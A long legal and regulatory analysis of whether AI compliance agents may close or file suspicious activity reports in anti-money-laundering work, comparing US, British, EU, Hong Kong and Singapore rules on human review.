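In February 2019 an unnamed American bank proposed what the British judges had found so hard to imagine. It asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, whether it could report structuring without a manual investigation. The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019) describes a process with five steps:

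1. Monitoring software looks for structuring in the accounts of US consumers, using a limited set of fixed rules, and produces an alert.
2. The bank removes any alert that may involve something more. An earlier SAR on the customer, an alert for a different kind of activity, or wires to or from certain high-risk countries at around the same time would each send the case to an investigator.
3. For the remaining alerts, software fills in the form and writes the narrative from the bank's records.
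4. The bank files the report, usually within 30 days of the alert.
5. Staff check a sample of the filed reports and correct any that left something out. If the customer triggers another alert within 90 days, or a law enforcement agency asks for the data behind the report, someone investigates by hand.

The caterer would not have qualified because she has a business account. Her wire to Turkey might also have excluded her, depending on the bank's list of countries. Treliant, a compliance consultancy, points out that even a basic structuring scheme usually involves moving the cash on by wire or cheque, so the plan covered only the simplest cases. According to Covington's *OCC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Automation of Certain SAR Filings* (2019), a note by a US law firm, structuring made up about 18% of SAR activity in a 2018 industry survey, and the plan could have automated only part of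 that.

The OCC found the plan consistent with its rules. Its lawyers accepted that the words "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" require some diligence, and that banks must generally review transactions before reporting them. But the review can be lighter where the judgment is simpler. Several cash transactions close together, all below the reporting threshold, "may provide an objective reason to suspect" structuring. The bank may look for an innocent explanation but doesn't have to.

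This reasoning relies on the objective test. The OCC claimed only that the transactions gave the bank a basis for suspicion, not that the software suspected anyone. That is still a significant step, because structuring depends on the customer's purpose. Someone who deposits $9,000 three times because her shop took in $9,000 three times is not structuring. The OCC was willing to let a bank report a customer's likely intention based on amounts and dates, without anyone considering other explanations.

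The OCC treated unusual activity differently. A bank has to report a transaction that doesn't fit the customer only if it knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". The OCC italicized that phrase and read it as requiring more investigation after an alert. Software can detect that the caterer has deposited far more than usual, but someone has to look for the reason.

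In 2019 the alternative to a bare alert was a manual investigation. An AI compliance agent now falls somewhere between the two because it can search for an explanation itself. The regulation requires the institution to examine the facts but doesn't specify that a person must do it, so on a literal reading an agent's search could count. But the OCC's letter refers throughout to manual reviews, and the OCC approved the plan on the condition that harder cases went to them. A bank that relied on an agent to examine the facts would go beyond what the letter allows.

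Treliant, a consultancy, took a stricter view soon after the letter came out, stating that machines "are not capable of rendering investigative judgment". This was an opinion about the software of the time, and Treliant offered no test results to support it. The OCC gave a narrower reason, that automated filing might let suspicious activity go unreported because nobody had looked more closely.

The approval also required the bank to keep reviewing the rules, and the OCC warned that the bank could still be in breach if the system missed structuring or built up a backlog of alerts. The OCC refused to promise that it would not take action over mistakes made during the trial.

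The OCC left two legal questions open. The first was whether automated reports would qualify for the safe harbor, the federal protection from lawsuits for banks that report customers. This matters to a bank whose software might report thousands of innocent people. The eCFR text covers any disclosure of a possible violation and doesn't mention how the bank decided to make it, which favours including automated reports. But the protection comes from a statute that FinCEN interprets, so the OCC gave no opinion. The second question was whether the plan complied with FinCEN's own reporting rule. That rule's wording is nearly identical to the OCC's, but FinCEN could interpret it differently, and the bank had asked FinCEN separately.

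Even so, KPMG's interviewee was too categorical. A US regulator accepted that software could take the last step before a SAR was filed, at least for one simple kind of case and with staff checking a sample afterwards. The regulator did not approve closing any alert automatically, because every alert in the plan led to a report or an investigation. Banks in 2026 do nearly the opposite, with software agents closing alerts and people approving reports.

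### Three answers, and where each one fails

The British cases mostly support the view that only a person can suspect. Da Silva depended on what someone thinks, K Ltd on whether an employee suspects, and the Shah trial on which person's mind was the bank's. But if software can't suspect, a bank could reduce the number of customers it suspects by employing fewer people to look at them. The objective test was not written for AI agents, but it is the only part of the reporting duty that would discourage this.

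Perhaps a bank can suspect through its systems, just as it can approve a loan through them. This is easier to argue in the United States, where the duty to report falls on the bank rather than on an employee. The examiners' manual, as quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2017), also refers to what "the organization" knows or has reason to suspect.

It is hard to decide which output would count as a suspicion. If every alert did, banks would suspect huge numbers of innocent customers, and British banks would have to hold their payments. It would be more sensible to count only the conclusion an agent reaches after gathering the records. This would also fit Da Silva, which allows for a suspicion that someone considers and then dismisses, since an agent can flag a customer early in its search and clear her later. But neither the British judges nor the OCC accepted that a company can suspect something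 when none of its people do. The starting assumption in the Shah trial was that a natural person had to hold the suspicion.

A third argument is that it doesn't matter whether software has a mind, because a bank must report a customer if the facts give it reason to suspect her. This is the most convincing answer for the American duty to report, and it is essentially how the OCC reached its decision. The argument also applies to closed alerts. If an agent closes the caterer's alert although the file shows deposits just under the limit and six other customers paying the same Turkish company, the bank probably had reason to suspect her, whatever the agent concluded, and can't use the software as an excuse.

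The objective test helps less in Britain because section 330 concerns what an individual learned in the course of her work, so the facts have to reach somebody. The test also does not clearly protect a bank that delays a payment. HSBC's defence rested on an unwritten term in its contract with Shah, which allowed it to refuse an instruction if it suspected money laundering and did not have official consent to proceed. The judges held that a real suspicion was enough even without reasonable grounds. It seems to follow that reasonable grounds nobody noticed would not be enough, though no court in the case had to decide that.

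### A finding that nobody reads

Suppose an agent finishes investigating the caterer on 1 June. It concludes that she probably structured her deposits, points out the six other customers and recommends a SAR. The finding goes into a queue, and nobody opens it until 15 July.

In the United States, the bank probably had reason to suspect her on 1 June. Its records showed $27,400 in cash deposited over three days in amounts just under the limit. Those amounts alone may not be enough (US agencies addressed this question in their October 2025 answers on SARs), but the wire and the shared payee strengthen the case. The bank had these facts whether or not anyone had read the finding.

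It is harder to say whether the report is late. The rule gives a bank 30 days from the "initial detection of facts that may constitute a basis for filing". The examiners' manual starts the count when the bank has reason to suspect the customer, which is normally after a review rather than at the alert. If the agent's investigation counts as that review, the report was due on 1 July and the bank is two weeks late, but if only a person's review counts, the 30 days have barely begun.

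Under the second reading, a bank would benefit from leaving findings unread, and the OCC's warning about backlogs suggests that an examiner would not accept this for long. The unnamed bank in the 2019 letter planned to file within 30 days of the alert, so it did not have to decide which reading was right. A bank with compliance agents could do something similar by counting the 30 days from the date of the agent's finding.

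The result would probably be different if the caterer banked in Birmingham, England. Nobody suspected her before 15 July. No employee saw the information, so it's hard to identify anyone who had reasonable grounds for suspicion under section 330. Section 331 applies when an employee reports something to the nominated officer, and no employee did. A prosecutor could argue that the company itself had reasonable grounds, but none of these cases decided whether a company can. The same unread finding could therefore put an American bank in breach of its reporting duty without anyone at a British bank having committed the offence of failing to report.

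That would change if a person saw even part of the finding. A team leader who notices the caterer in a list headed "probable structuring" may well have reasonable grounds to suspect her, even without reading the evidence. If the team leader then does nothing, they could face prosecution personally.

The British bank has a more immediate problem if the agent also stops the caterer's next payment, because she can sue for breach of contract. The bank must prove that it suspected her when it refused to pay, and it would have a complete log of the agent's work but no witness who had suspected anything. Some banks' contracts expressly allow them to hold payments when they suspect money laundering, according to Shah's lawyers. A bank that wanted its agent to stop payments on its own would need a contract term that also covered the agent's findings, or a nominated officer who read them quickly. HSBC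 reported each of its suspicions within two days of the customer's instruction, a delay Hamblen did not consider unreasonable.

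## What do US supervisors expect of human judgment in an automated programme?

US supervisors expect some human judgment. Most of that expectation is in guidance, which affects what examiners ask to see but doesn't have the force of law. The federal rules on suspicious activity reports make the bank responsible for reporting and require it to put an individual in charge of its anti-money-laundering programme. They don't require a person to approve reports, and they let the bank choose who decides each case. State regulators can add their own requirements.

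The binding rules are the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations. Examiners also use the FFIEC manual, and three newer documents are relevant to AI agents. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with four banking regulators, explains when banks must file reports and what records they must keep. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces new guidance on statistical models. FinCEN (2026) proposes rewriting the rule on anti-money-laundering programmes.

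| Document | Force | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act and programme rule | Binding | An individual runs the programme, staff get training, and someone independent tests it. |
| Reporting rule | Binding | The bank must report. The rule names no decision maker. |
| FFIEC manual | Instructions to examiners | The bank should have a sound process for deciding. |
| October 2025 answers | The agencies' reading of existing rules | Nobody has to record why the bank did not file. |
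| April 2026 model guidance | Not enforceable | It excludes AI agents. |
| April 2026 programme rule | Proposal | An individual in the US runs the programme. |

### The people the law does require

According to Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026), the Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank's programme to have internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. FinCEN's existing rule for banks describes the compliance officer as one or more individuals responsible for day-to-day compliance, so an automated agent could not hold that job.

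None of these requirements concerns a decision about a particular customer. The compliance officer is responsible for how the bank reaches its decisions, and she could meet every requirement while software makes most of those decisions.

The statute might go further, because Congress required in 2020 that "persons in the United States" both hold and carry out the duty to establish, maintain and enforce a programme, and that regulators be able to reach and supervise them. Read literally, this is the closest federal law comes to saying that people must do the work, since an AI agent isn't a person and can't attend a meeting with regulators.

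However, the argument over this phrase has been about where staff work. Many banks employ compliance staff abroad, and commenters on an earlier version of FinCEN's programme rule, proposed in 2024, said that moving those jobs to the US would be extremely costly. FinCEN now proposes that only the compliance officer must be in the US, and staff and contractors elsewhere could still do some of the work. If a bank can meet the duty while a contractor abroad investigates the caterer, it can probably also do so while an agent investigates, although FinCEN does not discuss agents at this point.

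An agent's location might also matter because banks generally may not share SARs with staff outside the United States, apart from limited exceptions such as sharing with a foreign head office. That restriction could apply if a vendor's engineers abroad can read the agent's draft reports.

FinCEN's rules require one kind of business, casinos with automated data processing, to use automated programs to help with compliance. FinCEN wants to delete that requirement, so that casinos may use such programs but don't have to.

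### When examiners defer to a decision not to file

The FFIEC manual assumes that people decide whether to file a suspicious activity report, and it tells examiners to assess how the bank reached its decision and normally not to challenge the decision itself. This makes sense for a close call such as the caterer's, because an examiner's view that she should have been reported would not show that the bank was wrong.

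Deferring to the bank's decision makes less sense when an agent closes alerts in bulk. Suppose an agent treats payments to a marquee company as proof of seasonal trade, and closes 3,000 alerts a year for that reason. An examiner who finds one bad closure among them has probably found a fault in the process, and examiners have no reason under the manual to defer to a faulty process. The bank also can't easily defend a judgment it has made thousands of times as a close call on one customer.

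In its 2026 proposal, FinCEN cites the manual's chapter on SARs and accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A programme can be effective, in FinCEN's view, without preventing every minor misuse of the bank. By that standard, an examiner should not treat every wrong closure as a failure of the programme, whether a junior reviewer or an agent made it.

### The October 2025 answers and the missing record

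Staff at many banks write a note when they decide not to file a SAR. In October 2025 the agencies said that neither the Bank Secrecy Act nor its regulations require or expect one. FinCEN had encouraged the practice in 2006 but never made it compulsory. If a bank still writes these notes, a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complicated investigations. The agencies said that these answers do not change the law or create new expectations.

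The saving would be fairly small. FinCEN earlier estimated that it takes 25 minutes to record why a case doesn't merit a report. At the invented bank described above, people investigate 10,000 cases a year and file reports on 4,200, leaving 5,800 decisions not to file. Dropping the notes would save about 2,400 hours a year, or a little more than one employee's working year.

The loss could be larger where an agent prepares the case. The agent logs its queries and reasoning, so the file on a closed case might hold ten pages of the agent's work but record only a click from the investigator. If she gave no reasons, nobody can later tell whether she checked the evidence or just approved the recommendation. HSBC's nominated officer could explain his unrecorded reasons in court, but no examiner will hear evidence on thousands of closed cases.

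The agencies' answer is defensible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that supervisors applied a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and a note that an investigator writes only to satisfy an examiner can show as little of her judgment as a click. An agent could also draft the note for her, which would make the file fuller without adding any of her judgment. A better record would be a sentence or two in the investigator's own words about what she looked at and why she agreed. The October answers allow banks to keep such a record but do not require them to keep any record at all.

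### No scheduled second look

The October 2025 answers say that banks don't have to conduct a separate review, "manual or otherwise", to check on a customer they have already reported. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time this came to mean a separate review of each reported customer.

FinCEN still gives a timetable for banks that prefer the old practice. If the caterer's bank detected her activity on 1 June, it would file by 1 July. The next 90 days would end on 29 September, and a report on any continuing activity would be due by 29 October.

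A bank that drops the scheduled reviews must still have controls reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. In practice, someone will look at the caterer again only if the bank's monitoring software flags her. The words "or otherwise" mean that the bank doesn't have to run a separate automated review of her either.

This matters for human judgment because the scheduled review was one of the few times someone looked at a customer without a new alert. If the caterer switched from cash deposits to something the software didn't recognise, an investigator doing her quarterly review might have noticed. But many of these reviews probably confirmed what the bank already knew, and an investigator freed from them can spend longer on new cases.

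### Deposits just below the limit

Banks had also been filing suspicious activity reports on customers mainly because their cash deposits came close to $10,000. The agencies said that amounts at or near the threshold do not, by themselves, oblige a bank to file. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid the reporting requirement.

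The caterer's three deposits would therefore not be enough on their own, though they are harder to explain given the wire to Turkey and how much smaller her deposits usually are.

The OCC's 2019 letter let one bank report simple structuring without an investigator. A footnote to the October answer says the answer should not be read to conflict with that letter, or with banks' ability to use "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems". The two documents are consistent if the letter concerns what a bank may report and the answer concerns what it must report.

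FinCEN's part in that footnote matters because the OCC's letter had left open whether the plan met FinCEN's own reporting rule. By jointly issuing the footnote, FinCEN has at least indicated that it doesn't object to the letter. FinCEN did not say in the footnote that it approved the plan, and the footnote does not extend the letter to AI agents or to activity more complicated than structuring.

### Model guidance that leaves agents out

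Banks use statistical models to set credit limits and to score customers for money-laundering risk. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on how to develop, test and control these models, and in 2021 regulators added a statement on models used for anti-money-laundering work. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the 2021 statement. The Federal Reserve calls its version of the new guidance SR 26-2.

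The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes fixed rules. The regulators also left out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank might use a fixed rule, a statistical model and a generative AI tool on the caterer's alert, and the guidance would cover only the statistical model.

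| Software | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that flags repeated deposits of $7,000 to $10,000 | No | It applies a fixed rule. |
| A statistical model that ranks alerts by risk | Yes | It turns data into an estimate. |
| An agent that investigates the alert and recommends closing it | No | The guidance excludes agentic AI. |

The guidance gives banks a method for checking the ranking model, but that model may only affect which alert an investigator opens first. The agent has more influence because it could determine whether anyone investigates at all.

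Being in scope imposes little on a bank, however. The OCC says that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. For their agents, banks lack a shared testing method that they and their examiners could both refer to.

Some people in the industry will welcome the withdrawal of the 2021 statement, because a bank can waste a lot of effort validating a model that only sorts a queue. When regulators asked for views in 2021, commenters worried that supervisors expected banks to apply the model guidance to their anti-money-laundering controls. A week before the withdrawal, FinCEN published its view that managing anti-money-laundering models under the guidance may be too burdensome, and that the guidance may be a poor fit for illicit finance.

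That objection is weaker for agents that decide or recommend. In the AMLBench tests, the choice of model greatly affected how much of the relevant evidence the agent submitted. A vendor that replaced one model with another could therefore change what a bank's agent reports without any change in the bank's own procedures. Model guidance is meant to cover testing before and after such a replacement.

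An AI agent outside the guidance is still subject to the binding rules. Its work is part of the bank's internal controls, so the compliance officer is responsible for it and the independent testers should examine it. The deadlines for filing SARs also apply. The regulators promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have.

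### FinCEN's proposed test of effectiveness

FinCEN announced its proposed programme rule on 7 April 2026. Under the proposal, a bank's programme would be effective if the bank established it properly and then carried it out "in all material respects". FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes establishing a programme as a matter of design and carrying it out as a matter of operation. A properly designed programme would include an assessment of the bank's risks and the four elements that the statute already requires.

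If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN could take enforcement action over the programme only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The same limit would apply to significant criticism from banking regulators acting on FinCEN's behalf. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views, unless the matter was urgent. Informal comments from examiners would not count as significant criticism.

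The invented bank's agent wrongly closed 450 of 90,000 alerts. The bank could argue that the mistakes were isolated if they had nothing in common, but if 400 of them arose because the agent consistently accepted any payment to an equipment supplier as legitimate, they would be harder to excuse and a regulator could call the failure systemic. FinCEN's examples of systemic failure include a monitoring system that misses material volumes or types of transactions.

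The limit protects a bank from action over its programme, but the duty to report suspicious transactions is in a separate rule. So FinCEN could apparently still penalise the bank for failing to file those reports.

The proposal also gives banks a reason to use AI. When deciding whether to take action against a bank, FinCEN's director would have to consider whether it had done innovative work that showed its programme was effective, including "effective use of artificial intelligence". Banks that experiment responsibly would not face a greater risk of action "solely" because they used new technology. A small bank would not have to use any particular tool.

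An agent would earn credit under this test only if it produced results. A bank would have a good argument if it could show that its agent had uncovered a network of companies and that investigators had used the report. Showing only that alerts now close in 17 seconds would be a weaker argument.

The list has no matching factor for careful human review, although the director could consider it under a general heading for other relevant factors. Neither FinCEN's discussion of AI nor the proposed rule for banks requires a person to check an agent's work or approve a SAR. FinCEN's 29 questions for the public about how the rule should work include one on how the director should weigh innovative tools, but none on who should review those tools' decisions.

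A more general requirement may apply to agents anyway. A bank would have to update its risk assessment promptly after any change that significantly altered its risks, and FinCEN mentions new risk-mitigation technology as a change that might qualify. If a bank let an agent close most of its alerts without reconsidering those risks, it might have failed to keep its programme's design up to date, and the limit on enforcement doesn't cover design failures.

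### Reactions, and where the proposal stands

FinCEN's 2024 version drew 86 comments. A few supporters liked its emphasis on flexibility and innovation. Others thought it was too prescriptive and would add cost without making programmes more effective, especially at smaller institutions. Nearly everyone who mentioned the six months allowed for compliance wanted more time. FinCEN has withdrawn that version, and the new one would give banks 12 months.

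Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 version would change. *AI And AML* (Gonzalez, Kleiner and Tsao, 2026) calls it the most significant overhaul of anti-money-laundering regulation in a generation, while a law firm's alert, Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), calls it "a small but meaningful step". The alert lists the effective deployment of AI and changes to the FFIEC manual among the reforms that the proposal leaves out. The alert is right that the proposal rewards AI without explaining how a bank should control it. Its test of the rule is whether banks send law enforcement better reports, which they could do with or without a person approving each one.

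Comments on FinCEN's proposed programme rule closed on 9 June. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator have proposed matching rules for the institutions they supervise. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a sponsored webinar, advised banks to prepare before a final rule came out, and there was no sign of one by the end of November. FinCEN published a different proposal on 17 November, about how banks identify the owners of corporate customers, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). That proposal doesn't affect who decides on SARs. Even if FinCEN had finished the programme rule in December 2026, banks would not have had to comply until December 2027.

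### How a bank's own policy can make review compulsory

No federal rule requires a person to review an agent's recommendation, but a bank can bind itself to that review by writing it into its programme. The proposal would require a bank to write its programme down, have its board or senior managers approve it, and carry it out. Much of this already applies, because the existing rule also requires banks to implement their programmes.

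Suppose a bank's written policy requires an investigator to review every closure the agent recommends, but the bank gives each investigator 300 closures a day, which leaves about 90 seconds for each. If investigators approve them without opening the files, the bank's policy is tier 3 but its practice is close to tier 1. FinCEN says it will not accept "paper programs" that meet the technical requirements but don't detect money laundering. An examiner could reasonably conclude that the bank was not carrying out its own programme.

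The bank could solve the problem by hiring more investigators or by giving them fewer cases. The OCC found that having too few investigators was one reason Bank of America left suspicious activity unreported, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). The bank could instead change its policy to say that staff check 1% of closures. They would then need to review only three of every 300, and the bank would be doing what it had promised.

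A bank that promises thorough human review therefore takes on more legal risk than one that openly promises less. The second bank would still have to show that its controls were reasonably designed, and an examiner might doubt that a 1% sample was enough for a new agent. But FinCEN also tells examiners not to override a bank's reasonable judgment about resources, so the second bank might well win that argument.

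FinCEN asked whether a bank's board should have to approve its written programme again after a significant change, such as a new monitoring architecture. If so, directors might have to vote before an agent began closing alerts. FinCEN also asked whether to stop requiring a written programme. That would save banks some paperwork, but it would make it harder for an examiner to prove that a bank had promised a human review and not done it.

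## What do supervisors in Britain, the EU and Asia expect?

Supervisors in the EU, Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore hold a bank responsible for what its software does, and none appears to have a general rule requiring a person to approve each closed alert. Hong Kong has pushed banks hardest to automate. Singapore has set out detailed expectations for controlling AI, but they don't start to apply until October 2027.

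| Place | Binding | Guidance and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act and anti-money-laundering law | The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI |
| Britain | The Proceeds of Crime Act and the FCA's rules | The FCA's statements about AI |
| Hong Kong | Laws on monitoring customers and reporting suspicion | Circulars on AI from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) |
| Singapore | Laws on monitoring customers and reporting suspicion | Guidelines on AI risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) |

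### Is a compliance agent high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The entry closest to financial crime investigation is point 5(b). It covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

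The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, excludes anti-money-laundering software from this exception, because the Commission doesn't regard anti-money-laundering work as fraud detection and other EU legislation already regulates it. But a compliance agent doesn't need the exception to avoid being classed as high-risk under point 5(b). That point covers judging whether someone can repay a loan, which is different from looking for money laundering.

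The answer changes if the bank also uses the agent for credit decisions. Suppose an agent investigates a man's personal account and gives him a risk score, and the bank designed the system to use that score in deciding whether he gets a mortgage. The Commission says an anti-money-laundering system may be high-risk if it is "functionally linked" to credit assessment and also intended for that purpose. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't change this, because the Commission would treat agents that jointly influence a decision as one system. A loan to the caterer's company would be different, because point 5(b) covers only natural persons and the Commission excludes systems that assess companies.

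Account closures are a less obvious case. The Commission includes bank accounts among the essential private services that point 5(b) is meant to protect, but says the list matters only where a system assesses creditworthiness. A customer would therefore have the Act's high-risk protections if an agent recommended closing her account because she seemed unable to manage an overdraft, but apparently not if it flagged her for suspected money laundering. In the second case, the EU's separate rules on automated decisions about customers may help her more.

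Annex III also covers some systems that police forces, or private companies acting on their behalf, use to profile suspects. A bank that monitors its customers to meet its own legal duty is probably not acting on behalf of the police. That would be harder to argue if an agency had asked the bank to run its agent on a named suspect.

The Irish law firm William Fry agrees in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* that anti-money-laundering systems will not ordinarily be high-risk. The guidelines are still a draft, though, and a court could read the Act differently even after the Commission adopts them.

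Human sign-off makes little difference to how the Act classifies a system. According to the Commission, a system's purpose determines its class, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A bank can't take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk class just by having an employee approve its output, although the employee's role may help to show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work. By the same reasoning, a bank could remove every investigator from its money-laundering alerts and let the agent decide rather than recommend, without making the agent high-risk.

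### What Article 14 would require

If an agent did count as high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people would need to understand its limits, interpret its output, and be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. They would also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how the bank uses it.

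Article 14 requires people to approve each decision for only one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, where normally two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. Since lawmakers limited that requirement to this use, a bank could reasonably argue that checking a sample would be enough for an agent that closes alerts. The people checking would still need the time and authority to reopen bad closures and switch the agent off. A bank that let an agent close 10,000 alerts a month with nobody assigned to watch it would struggle to comply.

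That question won't arise for most compliance agents, and the EU's anti-money-laundering law will matter more. It requires banks to monitor customers and report suspicions, however they do the work. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA, is meant to make supervision more consistent across member states. Its programme for 2026 to 2028 concentrates on a single rulebook, closer alignment among supervisors and better cooperation between financial intelligence units, according to a news summary on AMLP Forum's *HKMA publishes report promoting the adoption of network analytics capability*. AI is not among the priorities in that summary. Until AMLA issues more specific guidance, national supervisors will probably have to judge compliance agents under general rules about controls.

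### Britain applies its existing rules

The FCA regulates AI through its existing rules instead of writing a separate set. Those rules require a bank to have effective controls against financial crime and to make senior managers personally accountable for parts of the business. The FCA can therefore act against a bank whose AI agent wrongly closes alerts, even without a rule specific to agents.

The FCA's 2024 fine against Starling shows how this can work. One failing was that the bank's automated screening system had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. The system had plainly failed, so the FCA did not have to decide whether Starling should have used automation. An agent's mistakes could be harder to establish than a name missing from a list, because decisions such as closing the caterer's alert depend on judgment.

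In early 2026 the FCA opened the Mills Review of how AI will affect retail financial services in the long term. It could lead to new policy, but it doesn't change what banks must do now, and it covers much more than money laundering.

The clearest British requirement for human judgment is still the nominated officer's duty to consider internal reports. That duty doesn't apply when an agent closes an alert before anyone makes an internal report about it.

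*Managing AI risk in divergent regulatory landscape financial crime challenges*, a blog post from the British banking trade body UK Finance, describes firms rethinking their cross-border operations because British and EU rules are diverging. Many already run the same vendor's software in different configurations in different countries. A banking group could let an agent close alerts in one country but require an investigator's approval in another, even for customers who behave the same way.

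### Hong Kong wants banks to automate

In September 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent every bank it supervises a circular, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024). The circular told banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to give "due consideration" to using AI in their monitoring. These banks also had to study whether this was feasible, draw up a plan based on the results, and send the HKMA both documents, signed off by their boards, by the end of March 2025. The HKMA promised a dedicated team to help banks with the technology.

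This put pressure on banks to automate, but Hong Kong has no absolute requirement to automate transaction monitoring, according to a column in Banking Today (2025). The column divides a monitoring system into the software that produces alerts and a process for reviewing and acting on them. A bank that automates that process still has to show that the review takes place.

The HKMA was more specific about staff in an annex, *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024), which said that AI systems' preliminary assessments "replace the different levels of initial assessment manually conducted by staff". In the arrangement it describes, the system ranks cases by how likely they are to involve crime, and a single investigator can then review everything about one customer together. One investigator would see both the caterer's cash deposits and her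 wire to Turkey, which might once have gone to two reviewers as separate alerts.

That sentence is the closest any of these supervisors has come to accepting that software can do the first-level reviewer's job. But it leaves open whether an AI system would replace the first assessment by sending every case to an investigator in a better order, or by closing most cases so that no investigator sees them. The HKMA complains in the same passage about the effort banks waste on clearing false positives, which suggests that it expects some of them to disappear without manual work. It also says that the benefits depend on adequate testing and retraining, and that banks have found they need to balance technology with human expertise. The annex was about machine-learning systems, and the HKMA did not mention agents.

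The HKMA reports, without giving figures, that banks using AI file reports on a larger share of their alerts and that their monitoring is no less effective. A larger share is a good sign if the software has removed only innocent customers from the queue, but the share would also rise if the software had removed some launderers along with them. To tell the difference, a bank would have to investigate a sample of the alerts the software dismissed.

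Banks have responded quickly. By November 2025, 48 institutions had assessed whether they could use AI in this way and more than 30% were already using it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong law firm Timothy Loh LLP. The HKMA expected the share to pass 80% within 12 to 24 months. In June 2026, it announced a workshop on agentic AI and told banks to keep their plans under review and report new uses when asked (HKMA, 2026). Regulation Asia's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority* (2026) reports that the regulator wants measurable results within two years.

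Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement and anti-money laundering, signed the 2024 circular. He has since acknowledged that AI applications sometimes make decisions instead of merely assisting, but said that if the HKMA finds a problem with a bank's controls, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused it (The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026)). His warning doesn't require banks to involve a person in every case.

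Banks that praise human involvement may mean something other than having people approve individual decisions. In a case study published by Fintech News Hong Kong, one bank increased its detection of mule accounts, which criminals use to pass money along, by 30%. The article calls the "human-in-the-loop element" essential, but it is describing experts who trained the models and explained their needs to the technology team.

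### Singapore will ask how much autonomy an agent has

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes agents. In *From principles to practice*, the law firm Hogan Lovells described the draft as non-binding but expected MAS to look at AI governance more often during inspections.

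From October 2027, banks should have oversight arrangements in place, keep an inventory of the AI they use and be able to assess its risks, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. From October 2028, MAS will also expect controls such as testing, monitoring and human oversight. A bank that starts using an agent today therefore has almost two years to meet the human oversight expectations, although its existing anti-money-laundering duties apply throughout.

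The inventory should record each system's approved uses and the people accountable for it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The bank must then consider how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it performed badly. An agent that closes the caterer's alert would score high on autonomy. Its impact is harder to rate, because a wrongly closed alert rarely hurts the customer, while a mistake in MAS's examples of high-impact uses, credit decisions and insurance underwriting, does.

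However, MAS also wants banks to consider harm to themselves and other stakeholders, and a bank that repeatedly misses money laundering could face large fines. MAS accepts basic policies for tasks such as proofreading emails, but they would be hard to justify for financial crime investigations.

In its November 2025 draft, MAS also asked banks to account for automation bias and decision fatigue and to document when people intervened, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. This is more useful than only asking for a human in the loop, because approval from a tired or overly trusting reviewer can be worthless. A bank could follow it by recording how often reviewers disagree with the agent and limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a day.

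The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents. Companies working under a MAS initiative have already proposed a framework for deciding how an agent's actions are authorised, when a person must step in and what the system records. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes the framework, which banks don't have to adopt because it comes from industry.

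### What FATF and the Wolfsberg Group add

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards that countries turn into anti-money-laundering law. Its reporting standard applies when a financial institution suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime. The standard doesn't specify who or what must examine an alert. In its 2021 report on new technologies, FATF was broadly favourable to AI but recognised that banks may find it hard to explain a complex system's results to supervisors.

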